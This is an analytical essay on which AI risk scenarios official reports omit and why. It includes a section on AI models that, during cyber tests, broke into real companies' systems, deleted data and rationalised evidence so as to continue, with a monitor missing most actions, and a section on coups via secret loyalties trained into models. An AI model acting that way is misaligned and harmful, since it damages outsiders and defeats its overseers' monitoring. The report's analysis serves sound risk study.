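# Which AI risk scenarios official reports leave out, and why

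## Kinds of official report and ways a risk can be missing

Governments, international expert panels and AI companies publish documents on the dangers of artificial intelligence that they take seriously. Most of these documents cover general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as chatbots and the agents that write software or act online for a user. Legislators and journalists rely on these documents to decide what to worry about, so it matters which dangers the writers leave out and whether they had a good reason.

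Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, used to be the standard example of a risk that official reports neglected. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) now gives it a section of its own, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) includes it among the prominent risks. Critics often complain that official writers avoid whatever would embarrass a government or a company, but that complaint is partly out of date, since official reports in general no longer ignore loss of control. A critic has to name the document and the scenario, and say in what way the scenario is missing.

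### Who writes the reports and who can change them

The term "official report" covers three kinds of document: national AI strategies, international scientific assessments and companies' safety frameworks.

In a national AI strategy, a government states what it plans to do about AI, including where it will spend, what it will regulate, and how it will train workers or attract data centres. A head of government or a minister orders the strategy, officials or political advisers write it, and other ministries usually comment before the leadership approves it. In January 2025, for example, President Donald Trump ordered three White House advisers to draw up an AI action plan within 180 days, and the White House published it that July. Anyone senior enough in this process can delete a sentence, usually without having to explain why. Risk is seldom the main subject. A strategy is partly an advertisement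 to investors and voters, and its writers work for the government, whose own conduct is at issue in some of the scenarios below.

An international scientific assessment is a review of existing research that experts write for governments. Different bodies set up the two main ones. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, started the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. Nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations comment on the draft, as do companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers take up these comments "where appropriate", as Bengio and colleagues put it, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for the text, so neither governments nor companies have a veto.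 Britain is more closely involved than other countries, since its AI Security Institute supplies nine of the fourteen named members of the secretariat.

The UN General Assembly created the other assessment body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people applied, the Secretary-General recommended 40, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity, and their findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". By contrast, governments approve the policy summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. The members wrote their preliminary report in about three months, and the United Nations (2026) has announced a first comprehensive report for 2027. Governments do control the panel's mandate. The Assembly's resolution limits it to the non-military domain,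 and the members cannot change that limit.

Both groups of experts inform policy without recommending particular measures, and some people work with both. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the panel. Because of this overlap, when the two assessments agree on a risk or both omit one, that is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had no people in common.

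The third kind of report is the safety framework, in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The company commissions and writes the text itself, and can revise it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under this policy, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust that helps oversee the company. In the index of *Published company policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026, so any claim about what Anthropic leaves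 out needs to specify the version.

Companies first published these frameworks voluntarily, but some US states have since passed laws on them. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and review it every year. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a developer who makes a "material modification" must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, though the law doesn't define "material". Developers must also describe how they handle catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. New York and Illinois have passed laws on frameworks too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Legislatures can therefore now make a company include a risk in its framework that it might have preferred to leave out.

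A framework guides the company's own staff and gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. So far, frameworks serve the second purpose rather badly. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and found the commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them.

### Five forms of absence

A risk can be missing from a document in several ways, and some deserve more criticism than others. Suppose a country publishes an AI strategy, and the risk in question is that police will use AI to track people who attend protests.

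In a *declared exclusion*, the writers say that they will not cover a risk. For example, the invented ministry states in its introduction that policing is outside the scope of the strategy. The statement has to name the risk or the field. The United Nations panel meets this test when it excludes military AI and cites its founding resolution. The panel also writes that it aims to cover only some of the most pressing risks, not every possible one, but this does not meet the test because it names no risk or field.

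In a *bare mention*, the writers name the risk but do not analyse it. The ministry lists "surveillance" among nine concerns in a single sentence and never comes back to it. For a risk to count as analysed, the writers need only explain how the harm could come about or give some evidence of how likely or serious it is. Length is a poor guide, since writers can do either in one good paragraph and may do neither in a page of headings.

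A *missing actor* is harder to spot, because the report does cover the subject. The ministry's chapter on covert tracking deals with stalkers and data brokers but not the police. The United Nations panel is a real example of one form of absence producing another. It may not discuss military matters, so it places the military side of chemical and biological misuse outside its mandate, and its list of evidence gaps includes chemical and biological misuse only "by non-State actors". This leaves states out of a topic that many readers would not think of as military. The panel does explain this in a short passage near the end.

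In a *silent absence*, the writers neither mention the risk nor exclude it. The ninety-page strategy never mentions the tracking of protesters, and no statement of scope excludes policing. Readers are most suspicious of this kind of absence but have the least evidence for judging it, because the writers give no reason for the omission. It is also the easiest kind to allege by mistake, for instance after searching the text for the wrong word.

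A *withheld finding* is a risk that someone studied without publishing the results. The ministry commissions research on police tracking, receives it, and leaves it out of the published strategy. Readers normally cannot detect this from the document and must rely on leaks, former staff or freedom-of-information requests, unless the publisher discloses the omission. Anthropic commits to doing so in its Risk Reports, the periodic assessments that accompany its framework. It may cut material for reasons such as legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, but it will disclose that each cut exists and aim to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees see the full text. A disclosed cut is still a withheld finding, but outsiders can ask about it.

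### The twelve scenarios

A scenario is a described course of events with an actor, a use or failure of AI, and a harm. "Surveillance" is only a topic. "The police use AI to identify everyone at a protest and arrest them afterwards" is a scenario, and a reader can check whether a document covers it. The scenario list has twelve entries:

- Government surveillance and repression, or government misuse for short: a state uses AI against its own population, for example to watch it or to silence opponents.
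- Power seizure: a small group, in or out of office, uses AI to take or keep power unlawfully.
- Loss of control: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.
- Military use: armed forces use AI to choose targets, fight or command, and cause unlawful deaths or an escalation nobody wanted.
- Misuse by a company's own leadership: the heads of an AI company turn its models to harmful ends of their own, past the checks that bind customers.
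- Harm from internal deployment: a company does damage by using its own models in-house, before or without public release.
- AI-assisted biological or chemical attack: attackers use AI to make, obtain or spread a weapon of this type.
- Cyberattack: attackers use AI to find flaws in computer systems and break into, steal from or disable them.
- Mass manipulation: someone uses AI to change the beliefs or votes of large numbers of people by deceptive means.
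- Concentration of economic power: a few firms or countries gain such a hold on AI and its profits that everyone else depends on them.
- Gradual loss of human influence: people hand over decisions to AI step by step, until voters, workers and officials no longer steer their own institutions.
- Harmful interactions among many AI agents: systems that behave acceptably alone do harm together, for example by colluding or by passing on one another's errors.

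Some of the categories overlap. If a chief executive used a company's models to overturn an election, that would count as both power seizure and misuse by leadership, while using them to spy on a competitor would count only as misuse by leadership. Loss of control and gradual loss of human influence are easier to tell apart than they sound, because people can gradually lose influence even if every system involved does exactly what its owner asked.

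Labels can make a report's coverage of a scenario look greater or smaller than it is, so a fair reading compares the events described. Bengio and colleagues' section on "risks to human autonomy" mainly discusses whether reliance on AI weakens individual users' critical thinking and how companion apps affect lonely people, although its title suggests gradual loss of human influence. The United Nations panel warns that concentrated AI capabilities "could enable authoritarian capture", which is close to a power seizure, though the panel doesn't use that phrase there.

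The list leans towards power, conflict and control. It has no entry for harm to children, the poor performance of AI in most of the world's languages, or energy use, all of which the UN panel discusses at some length. A document that covers few of these twelve scenarios can still be good on other subjects.

### When an absence counts as an omission

The groups that write official reports divide up the work, so one group may cover a risk that another leaves out. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. For the second edition, published in February, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and named the UN panel as one of the bodies looking at broader concerns. That edition has no chapter on privacy, but the panel covered privacy and the environment five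 months later.

The same holds inside a single company. Anthropic restricts its framework to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects. Where laws such as California's go further than the framework, it responds in separate documents. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), company frameworks focus mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. This focus varies, however, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks specific to a field of use. It would be unreasonable to fault any of these companies for not covering states' arms policy.

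Official bodies can also use division of labour as an excuse for leaving out a risk. If a body says that a risk is someone else's responsibility, a critic can check by looking for the other body and reading what it has published. The UN panel names no other body in the passage where it sets military AI aside. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in other UN forums, but those discussions may not cover, for example, AI-assisted biological weapons held by a state. If every body leaves a risk to another and none examines it, the risk remains unexamined even though each body declared the omission.

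A critic who claims that a report omits a risk also needs a list of risks fixed before reading. No document covers everything, so a critic who chooses the risk afterwards will always find one that is missing, and will tend to find it in the documents of people he already distrusts. With a fixed list, the critic checks a Chinese strategy, a British one and an American company's framework against the same twelve questions, and has to report every answer, including those that don't support his argument.

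Each risk on the list needs evidence from outside the official reports that it belongs there. Without this requirement, an author could add far-fetched risks and then fault governments for ignoring them. The evidence must come from outside because, if official reports alone were used to decide which risks are real, a risk missing from all of them could never count as an omission. It can consist of recorded events, court findings, experiments or, more weakly, a well-argued account of how the harm would unfold. The evidence varies considerably between scenarios. Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks with robust empirical evidence from those that rest on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Omitting a risk from the first group is more serious, since a cautious writer might reasonably have waited for more evidence before including one from the second.

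A missing risk also counts as an omission only if evidence of it was available when the report was written. Bengio and colleagues drew on work published before December 2025, so an incident from the summer of 2026 may be a reason to revise their text, but it cannot show that they left anything out.

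## Evidence on government misuse and loss of control from outside the reports

Evidence of government misuse from outside the official reports includes a court judgment, a UN investigation and leaked police files, some of it public since 2019. The evidence on loss of control is newer and harder to interpret. In a terrible recent case of military use, outsiders still can't tell how much AI mattered. The argument for treating power seizure as a risk is about the future.

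### Government surveillance and repression

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police found pictures of this online and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a demonstration. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The Russian government never said plainly whether it had used facial recognition, but the judges inferred that it had because nothing else explained how the police had identified him so quickly.

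That case matches the scenario almost exactly, though it concerns one man and a fine. Surveillance in the Chinese region of Xinjiang has had far larger effects. In the *China Cables* (2019), the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked police bulletins about a platform that pools data on residents and flags people as suspicious. In one week of June 2017, it flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. Much of the flagging may have followed simple rules, so it is less clear how much AI contributed. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in March 2025 that the authorities there had used drones, facial recognition at a university gate and a reporting app to enforce the headscarf law.

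General-purpose AI has since made this work cheaper. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company found among its users between January and July 2026. The largest was in Mali, where a single consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved, but at the consultant's request the platform writes a dossier on any phone number without requiring an order. Anthropic banned the account, but this had little effect on the finished platform, which runs in Mali on other models.

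Anthropic banned 16 accounts that it links to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One of these bodies claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, and used Claude to pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts from about 155,000 tweets. In China, a user whom Anthropic connects to a police academy obtained a document from Claude naming ten private citizens for "control", a category that includes coercive summonses and close monitoring. Claude had refused an earlier version of the request. Another Chinese user, apparently a local state security bureau, used Claude to produce daily briefings on dissidents abroad and asked it for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

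The attributions are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations behind them. The company is most confident about Iran and less confident about some of the Chinese cases. It reports some facts that embarrass it, including that its safeguards let through many of the Iranian requests for surveillance software. It sees only what happens on its own service, so these cases are a minimum. The cases don't show what happened to the people under surveillance. For Mali, Anthropic cites the US State Department and Human Rights Watch on the detention and abduction of opposition figures and journalists, but nobody has tied a particular arrest to the platform.

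Any report from 2025 or 2026 could have used the Moscow judgment and the Xinjiang files, but Anthropic published its cases in September 2026, too late for the current *International AI Safety Report*.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The U.S. government and the AI company Anthropic have fought over whether a supplier may prohibit certain uses of its AI by contract. U.S. defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses".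 Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that legislators did not have in mind when they wrote the existing law. The second argument matters for government misuse because, if the law is out of date, a government can promise to obey it and still do a great deal that citizens would object to.

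On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

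The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process. She didn't believe that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary Emil Michael was still sending Amodei contract language with the comment "we are very close here".

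On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation. The two courts therefore disagree about both the government's motive and the law. Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case.

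Neither court found that the government had used AI to watch Americans or planned to. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for the two disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute is therefore much weaker evidence of misuse than the Moscow case. It does show that the department would not sign a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of citizens. But such a contract could have done little, because Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once it has delivered it, and would probably never learn of a breach, since it can't see what military users ask Claude.

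### The argument that AI could enable coups

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to gain a veto over the armed forces. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that one day nobody will have such a veto.

The argument starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A general needs soldiers who follow orders, a president who means to ignore an election needs officials and police who will go along, and both need people to keep the economy running afterwards. Any of these people may refuse, and the fear of refusal deters many plots before they start. The prediction is that AI systems will become able to do these people's jobs, including the fighting. Whoever controls the systems will then no longer need the people, so their refusal will no longer be much of an obstacle.

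A head of state could gain such control by openly replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. People inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model. The model would pass its tests and work normally in an army until those people needed it. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking until they were strong enough to seize power. Davidson and his co-authors conclude that a very small group, perhaps a single person, could take over even an established democracy. Their recommendations include audits for secret loyalties, wider access to the best models and buying military AI from several suppliers.

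The obvious objection is that AI can't yet replace soldiers. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't, and armies change their equipment slowly. But AI has begun to replace office workers. Anthropic reports that a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs, which once had many teams of analysts, is now a single office with an AI assistant. The consultant in Mali used Claude in place of an engineering department. Each person replaced is one fewer who might refuse or talk to a journalist. Still, the argument depends on AI that can also do soldiers' work, such as holding a capital city against a hostile crowd, which is far beyond compiling dossiers.

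A second objection is that companies compete, so no small group will have the best models to itself for long. This is a good answer to fears about a rogue chief executive, but a weaker one to fears about a head of government, who can choose among suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns, and one of them had a contract within days.

The US government has argued in court that something like a secret loyalty is a real danger, though sceptics can also doubt that anyone could hide one from colleagues and testers. In his memorandum against Anthropic, Michael warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" in Claude. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to support this and noted that the department and its cloud suppliers test every model before using it. Government lawyers had argued before her in July that AI models are too large and opaque to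 inspect the way hardware is inspected. Judge Neomi Rao, who later voted for the government on appeal, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeals court's hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the lawyers and Rao are right about the opacity, a loyalty that a developer had deliberately built in would also be hard to find.

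No one has recorded an attempted coup of this type, and the argument provides a mechanism but no evidence of how likely it is. The mechanism is enough to justify a few paragraphs in a report on general-purpose AI, but a cautious writer could reasonably decline to give it a chapter.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment. The models had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, according to *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026). Anthropic then searched its own records and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In August it found a fourth incident, from January.

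All four happened in exercises in which testers ask a model to break into a practice target. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration there was. The outcomes differed:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
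- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, and stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Other developers and testers had similar incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta and Google also confirmed incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies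 in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that it had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

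None of these incidents meets the definition of loss of control above, which requires that people have no clear way to regain control. Each run involved a single copy of a model and ended after 10 to 34 hours of work. Anthropic found no hidden goals, no coordination between copies and no attempt to conceal evidence. The testers had also deliberately run the models without the safeguards that public users get. The incidents more closely match another scenario on the list, harm from internal deployment, because companies damaged outsiders' systems while testing their own models.

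The incidents bear on loss of control mainly because nobody noticed them at the time, and people can stop a model only if they know what it is doing. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July went back as far as April, and the January one stayed undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic later tested one of its automated monitors on Mythos 5's actions, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of them. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as fake. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Other monitors did better, and the company's newer ones catch this behaviour reliably.

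Newer models also behave better, though still poorly. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts real-world behavior.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models did the damage. Anthropic has an interest in playing the incidents down, but also some interest in playing them up, because it cites them in support of slowing the development of advanced AI. It has given METR, an evaluation group, access to the transcripts and to its staff for an independent investigation. Both main international assessments already discuss loss of control, so the incidents are more useful for judging how later editions treat the subject than for showing that earlier ones neglected it.

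### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the dead were children. The US military has since tightened its targeting procedures but has not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

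The underlying mistake seems fairly clear. The site had changed, and the military had not adequately updated its intelligence record, as Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. The dispute is about what AI added to that mistake. US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, and Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Bloomberg's sources, officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, named overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. This summary of Bloomberg's reporting comes from Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter article whose headline makes AI sound like the only cause.

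Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but at the speed Maven allows, a person can approve a target without checking it. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or over 40 an hour, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

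The strike would quite possibly have happened without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and blamed outdated maps. US commanders evidently don't regard AI as the main problem, since their new procedures use more of it to verify intelligence. The Pentagon's review might answer the question, but it had not been released by late November, so for now it counts as a withheld finding.

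Evidence on military use goes back further than Minab. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 cited intelligence officers who said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The Israeli army denied that Lavender was a list of people to attack.

### Ranking the scenarios by strength of evidence

The ranking depends on whether the harm has happened, whether AI clearly contributed, and whether sources independent of one another agree. The cases above provide evidence on five of the twelve scenarios. Anthropic's misuse report adds evidence on two more, cyberattack and mass manipulation.

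On cyberattacks, Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters who used AI while stealing more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. It also describes a suspected Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, part of which Microsoft had independently reported in July. The evidence on manipulation is weaker. An operation that Anthropic attributes to officials of the United Arab Emirates ran about 300 fake accounts and wrote testimony for other people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, but Anthropic can't confirm that the testimony reached its audience. A campaign in Kenya reached no real people.

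| Rank | Scenario | Best evidence | Main weakness | Earliest evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government misuse | A court judgment, a UN investigation, leaked police files | AI's share of the harm is unclear in some cases | 2019 |
| 2 | Cyberattack | Recorded break-ins and thefts | Mostly one company's attributions | November 2025 |
| 3 | Harm from internal deployment | Admissions by four AI companies | Limited damage so far | July 2026 |
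| 4 | Military use | The Minab strike | AI's part in the deaths is in dispute | April 2024 |
| 5 | Mass manipulation | Recorded campaigns | Little sign that they changed anyone's mind | September 2026 |
| 6 | Loss of control | Test incidents that went unnoticed for months | The scenario itself has not occurred | July 2026 |
| 7 | Power seizure | A detailed argument | No recorded attempt | April 2025 |

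The ranking measures only the evidence for each scenario, not how bad or likely the scenario is. Loss of control and power seizure could do far more damage than most of the scenarios ranked above them. But a writer could plausibly leave out power seizure because the evidence was too weak, and would need some other reason to leave out government misuse.

The last column shows only when the evidence described here became public. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic documented a largely autonomous hacking campaign by a suspected state group, so a report from early 2026 could have included it.

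The order of third and fourth place is debatable. The companies have admitted what their models did, whereas the account of AI's role in Minab relies on unnamed officials. If the Pentagon publishes its review and confirms that account, military use should move up to second place.

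## Competing explanations for leaving a risk out

Official reports sometimes leave out a risk, such as police surveillance, because somebody was afraid to mention it, as critics tend to assume. Writers also leave risks out for more ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of research or because another body is already responsible for them. Six explanations are plausible enough to test, but each can be tested only where it would produce a pattern in the documents that the others would not.

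### Six explanations and the patterns they predict

Reputational pressure comes from a publisher's wish to protect its own name. Writers under this pressure will leave out harms their own organisation could commit but discuss the same harms when others commit them. A company's safety framework would cover misuse of a model by customers but not by executives. A national strategy would condemn surveillance by a rival state but leave out surveillance at home.

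Diplomatic pressure leads writers to avoid accusing any state, even an unfriendly one, because the publisher needs other governments' signatures, money or goodwill. If this explains the omissions, reports should leave out more scenarios that blame states as more governments, with more varied political systems, get a say over the text, but keep those that blame criminals, companies or machines. National strategies help to distinguish diplomatic pressure from reputational pressure, because a government that worries only about its own image has no reason to leave out scenarios that blame foreign governments.

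If writers leave a risk out because the evidence for it is thin, their coverage should follow the strength of the evidence, no matter who is to blame for the risk, and they should add it to the next edition once someone has documented it well. Better documentation does not encourage writers to add a risk they left out because it was embarrassing.

If division of work is the reason, the missing risk should turn up in another body's publications, in some depth.

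A risk that is hard to measure is easy to mistake for one with thin evidence. A court accepted the evidence that the Moscow police tracked Nikolay Glukhin, but that evidence doesn't help a writer who needs a number, such as the share of a country's arrests that begin with a face match. If difficulty of measurement explains the omissions, writers will give most of their space to risks that have tests or counts, and a passing sentence to well-documented risks that nobody can count. Company frameworks are especially prone to this because they rely on tests of what a model can do. A tester can ask a model to find a flaw in a program and score the answer. But the consultant who built Mali's phone-monitoring platform mainly needed competent programming, which a test for dangerous capabilities wouldn't single out.

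Reports may leave material out for security reasons when the details would help an attacker or expose an intelligence source. This explains missing methods and results much better than missing topics, since nobody needs to hide the fact that terrorists might want a pathogen. Writers under this constraint name the risk, say in general terms how serious it is, and hold back the rest. Such omissions should be most common for biological, cyber and military scenarios. Secrecy can't easily explain silence about surveillance that courts and newspapers have already described.

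A single omission can have several of these causes. For example, two people in the same drafting meeting may want the same paragraph cut for different reasons.

### Surveillance and loss of control as a test

If writers left risks out only because the evidence was thin, they would cover government misuse such as surveillance, which has the best evidence of the twelve scenarios. They would leave out loss of control, or at least give it much less room, because it has not occurred and the case for it is more speculative. Diplomatic pressure would lead to the opposite pattern.

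A writer who feared offending governments would do the reverse, leaving out surveillance and keeping loss of control. A passage on surveillance needs to name states as examples, such as Russia, China, Iran and Mali. Their delegates are likely to object, as are those of countries that sell them the equipment. A passage on loss of control doesn't have to accuse any government. In that scenario the immediate cause of the harm is a machine and every country is a victim, so American and Chinese officials can sign the same paragraph. It may still offend them somewhat, because it suggests limits on an industry that both countries are proud of, but less than a passage on surveillance would.

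In this test, whether a report leaves out surveillance is more informative than whether it includes loss of control. A careful writer may include a speculative risk because the harm would be enormous, so a chapter on loss of control does little to show that the writers ignored the evidence. It is harder to justify leaving out surveillance in this way. Both main assessments of 2026 discuss loss of control, so their results depend on how they treat surveillance.

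If a report covers loss of control but omits state surveillance, thin evidence is a poor explanation, because the evidence for loss of control is thinner. Diplomatic pressure could explain the omission, but the writers may instead have left surveillance to human rights bodies or had no way to measure it. They may also have limited the report to certain kinds of risk. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, covers only frontier risks, and facial recognition is not a frontier capability.

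The actors a report omits can help distinguish between these explanations. If a report describes how stalkers and employers use AI to track people but omits the police, neither the scope rule nor the measurement problem explains much, because the technology is the same and only the user differs. If the report also leaves states out of other scenarios in which they do the harm, such as military use, and no other body covers those scenarios, diplomatic pressure is the best remaining explanation.

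Neither explanation is needed when a report covers both scenarios, although someone may have pushed unsuccessfully for an omission. A report that omits both may be about a different subject, such as how to build data centres.

### How an issue stays off the agenda

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how to study pressure that leaves no trace. The usual starting point is Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's *Two Faces of Power* (1962). Sociologists who studied American towns had concluded that small elites ran them. Political scientists, above all Robert Dahl in his study of New Haven, looked at who got their way in actual decisions and concluded that many groups shared power. Bachrach and Baratz objected that Dahl's method missed a second kind of power, which people exercise when they sustain the values and procedural rules that keep an issue from coming up at all.

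Bachrach and Baratz's best example comes from Dahl's own material. New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee, worked with a citizens' commission that never vetoed his proposals, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had practically no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might just as plausibly have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would dislike. The record of decisions would look the same in either case. No one has to plan this kind of influence, and they allowed that a dominant group may be unaware of its dominance because no one has ever seriously challenged it.

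*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) gave the name "nondecision-making" to the practice of limiting decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. It illustrates this with an existing study of a small town called Springdale, where school administrators had serious grievances. Rural values prevailed there, few of the leaders were professionals, and by tradition the town settled every issue by unanimous vote, so the administrators kept quiet without anyone having turned them down. Similarly, an expert on a drafting committee that works by consensus could leave out a risk because they expect a delegate to object.

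The 1963 article also explains why obedience reveals little about motive. Bachrach and Baratz imagine a Southern town in which white citizens comply with a court order to desegregate. Officials and businessmen comply because they fear punishment or lost profits. Some moderates accept the court's reasoning, and others accept only its right to decide. Another group follows people it respects, and most of the town conforms with little awareness of the issue. An author who drops a passage on surveillance at a ministry's request could likewise fear losing a job, find the ministry's argument convincing, or defer to a senior colleague. Critics who speak of pressure usually mean only the first of these.

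These articles take their evidence from rereading other people's case studies, and this was the main complaint against them. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, noted that no one, including the inventors of the concept, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. He thought the necessary data were hard or impossible to obtain, and that even the obtainable data would not support sensible conclusions. In his later *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"*, a reply to another political scientist, Wolfinger took it that he and Frey agreed that the research procedures Bachrach and Baratz had proposed were unsatisfactory.

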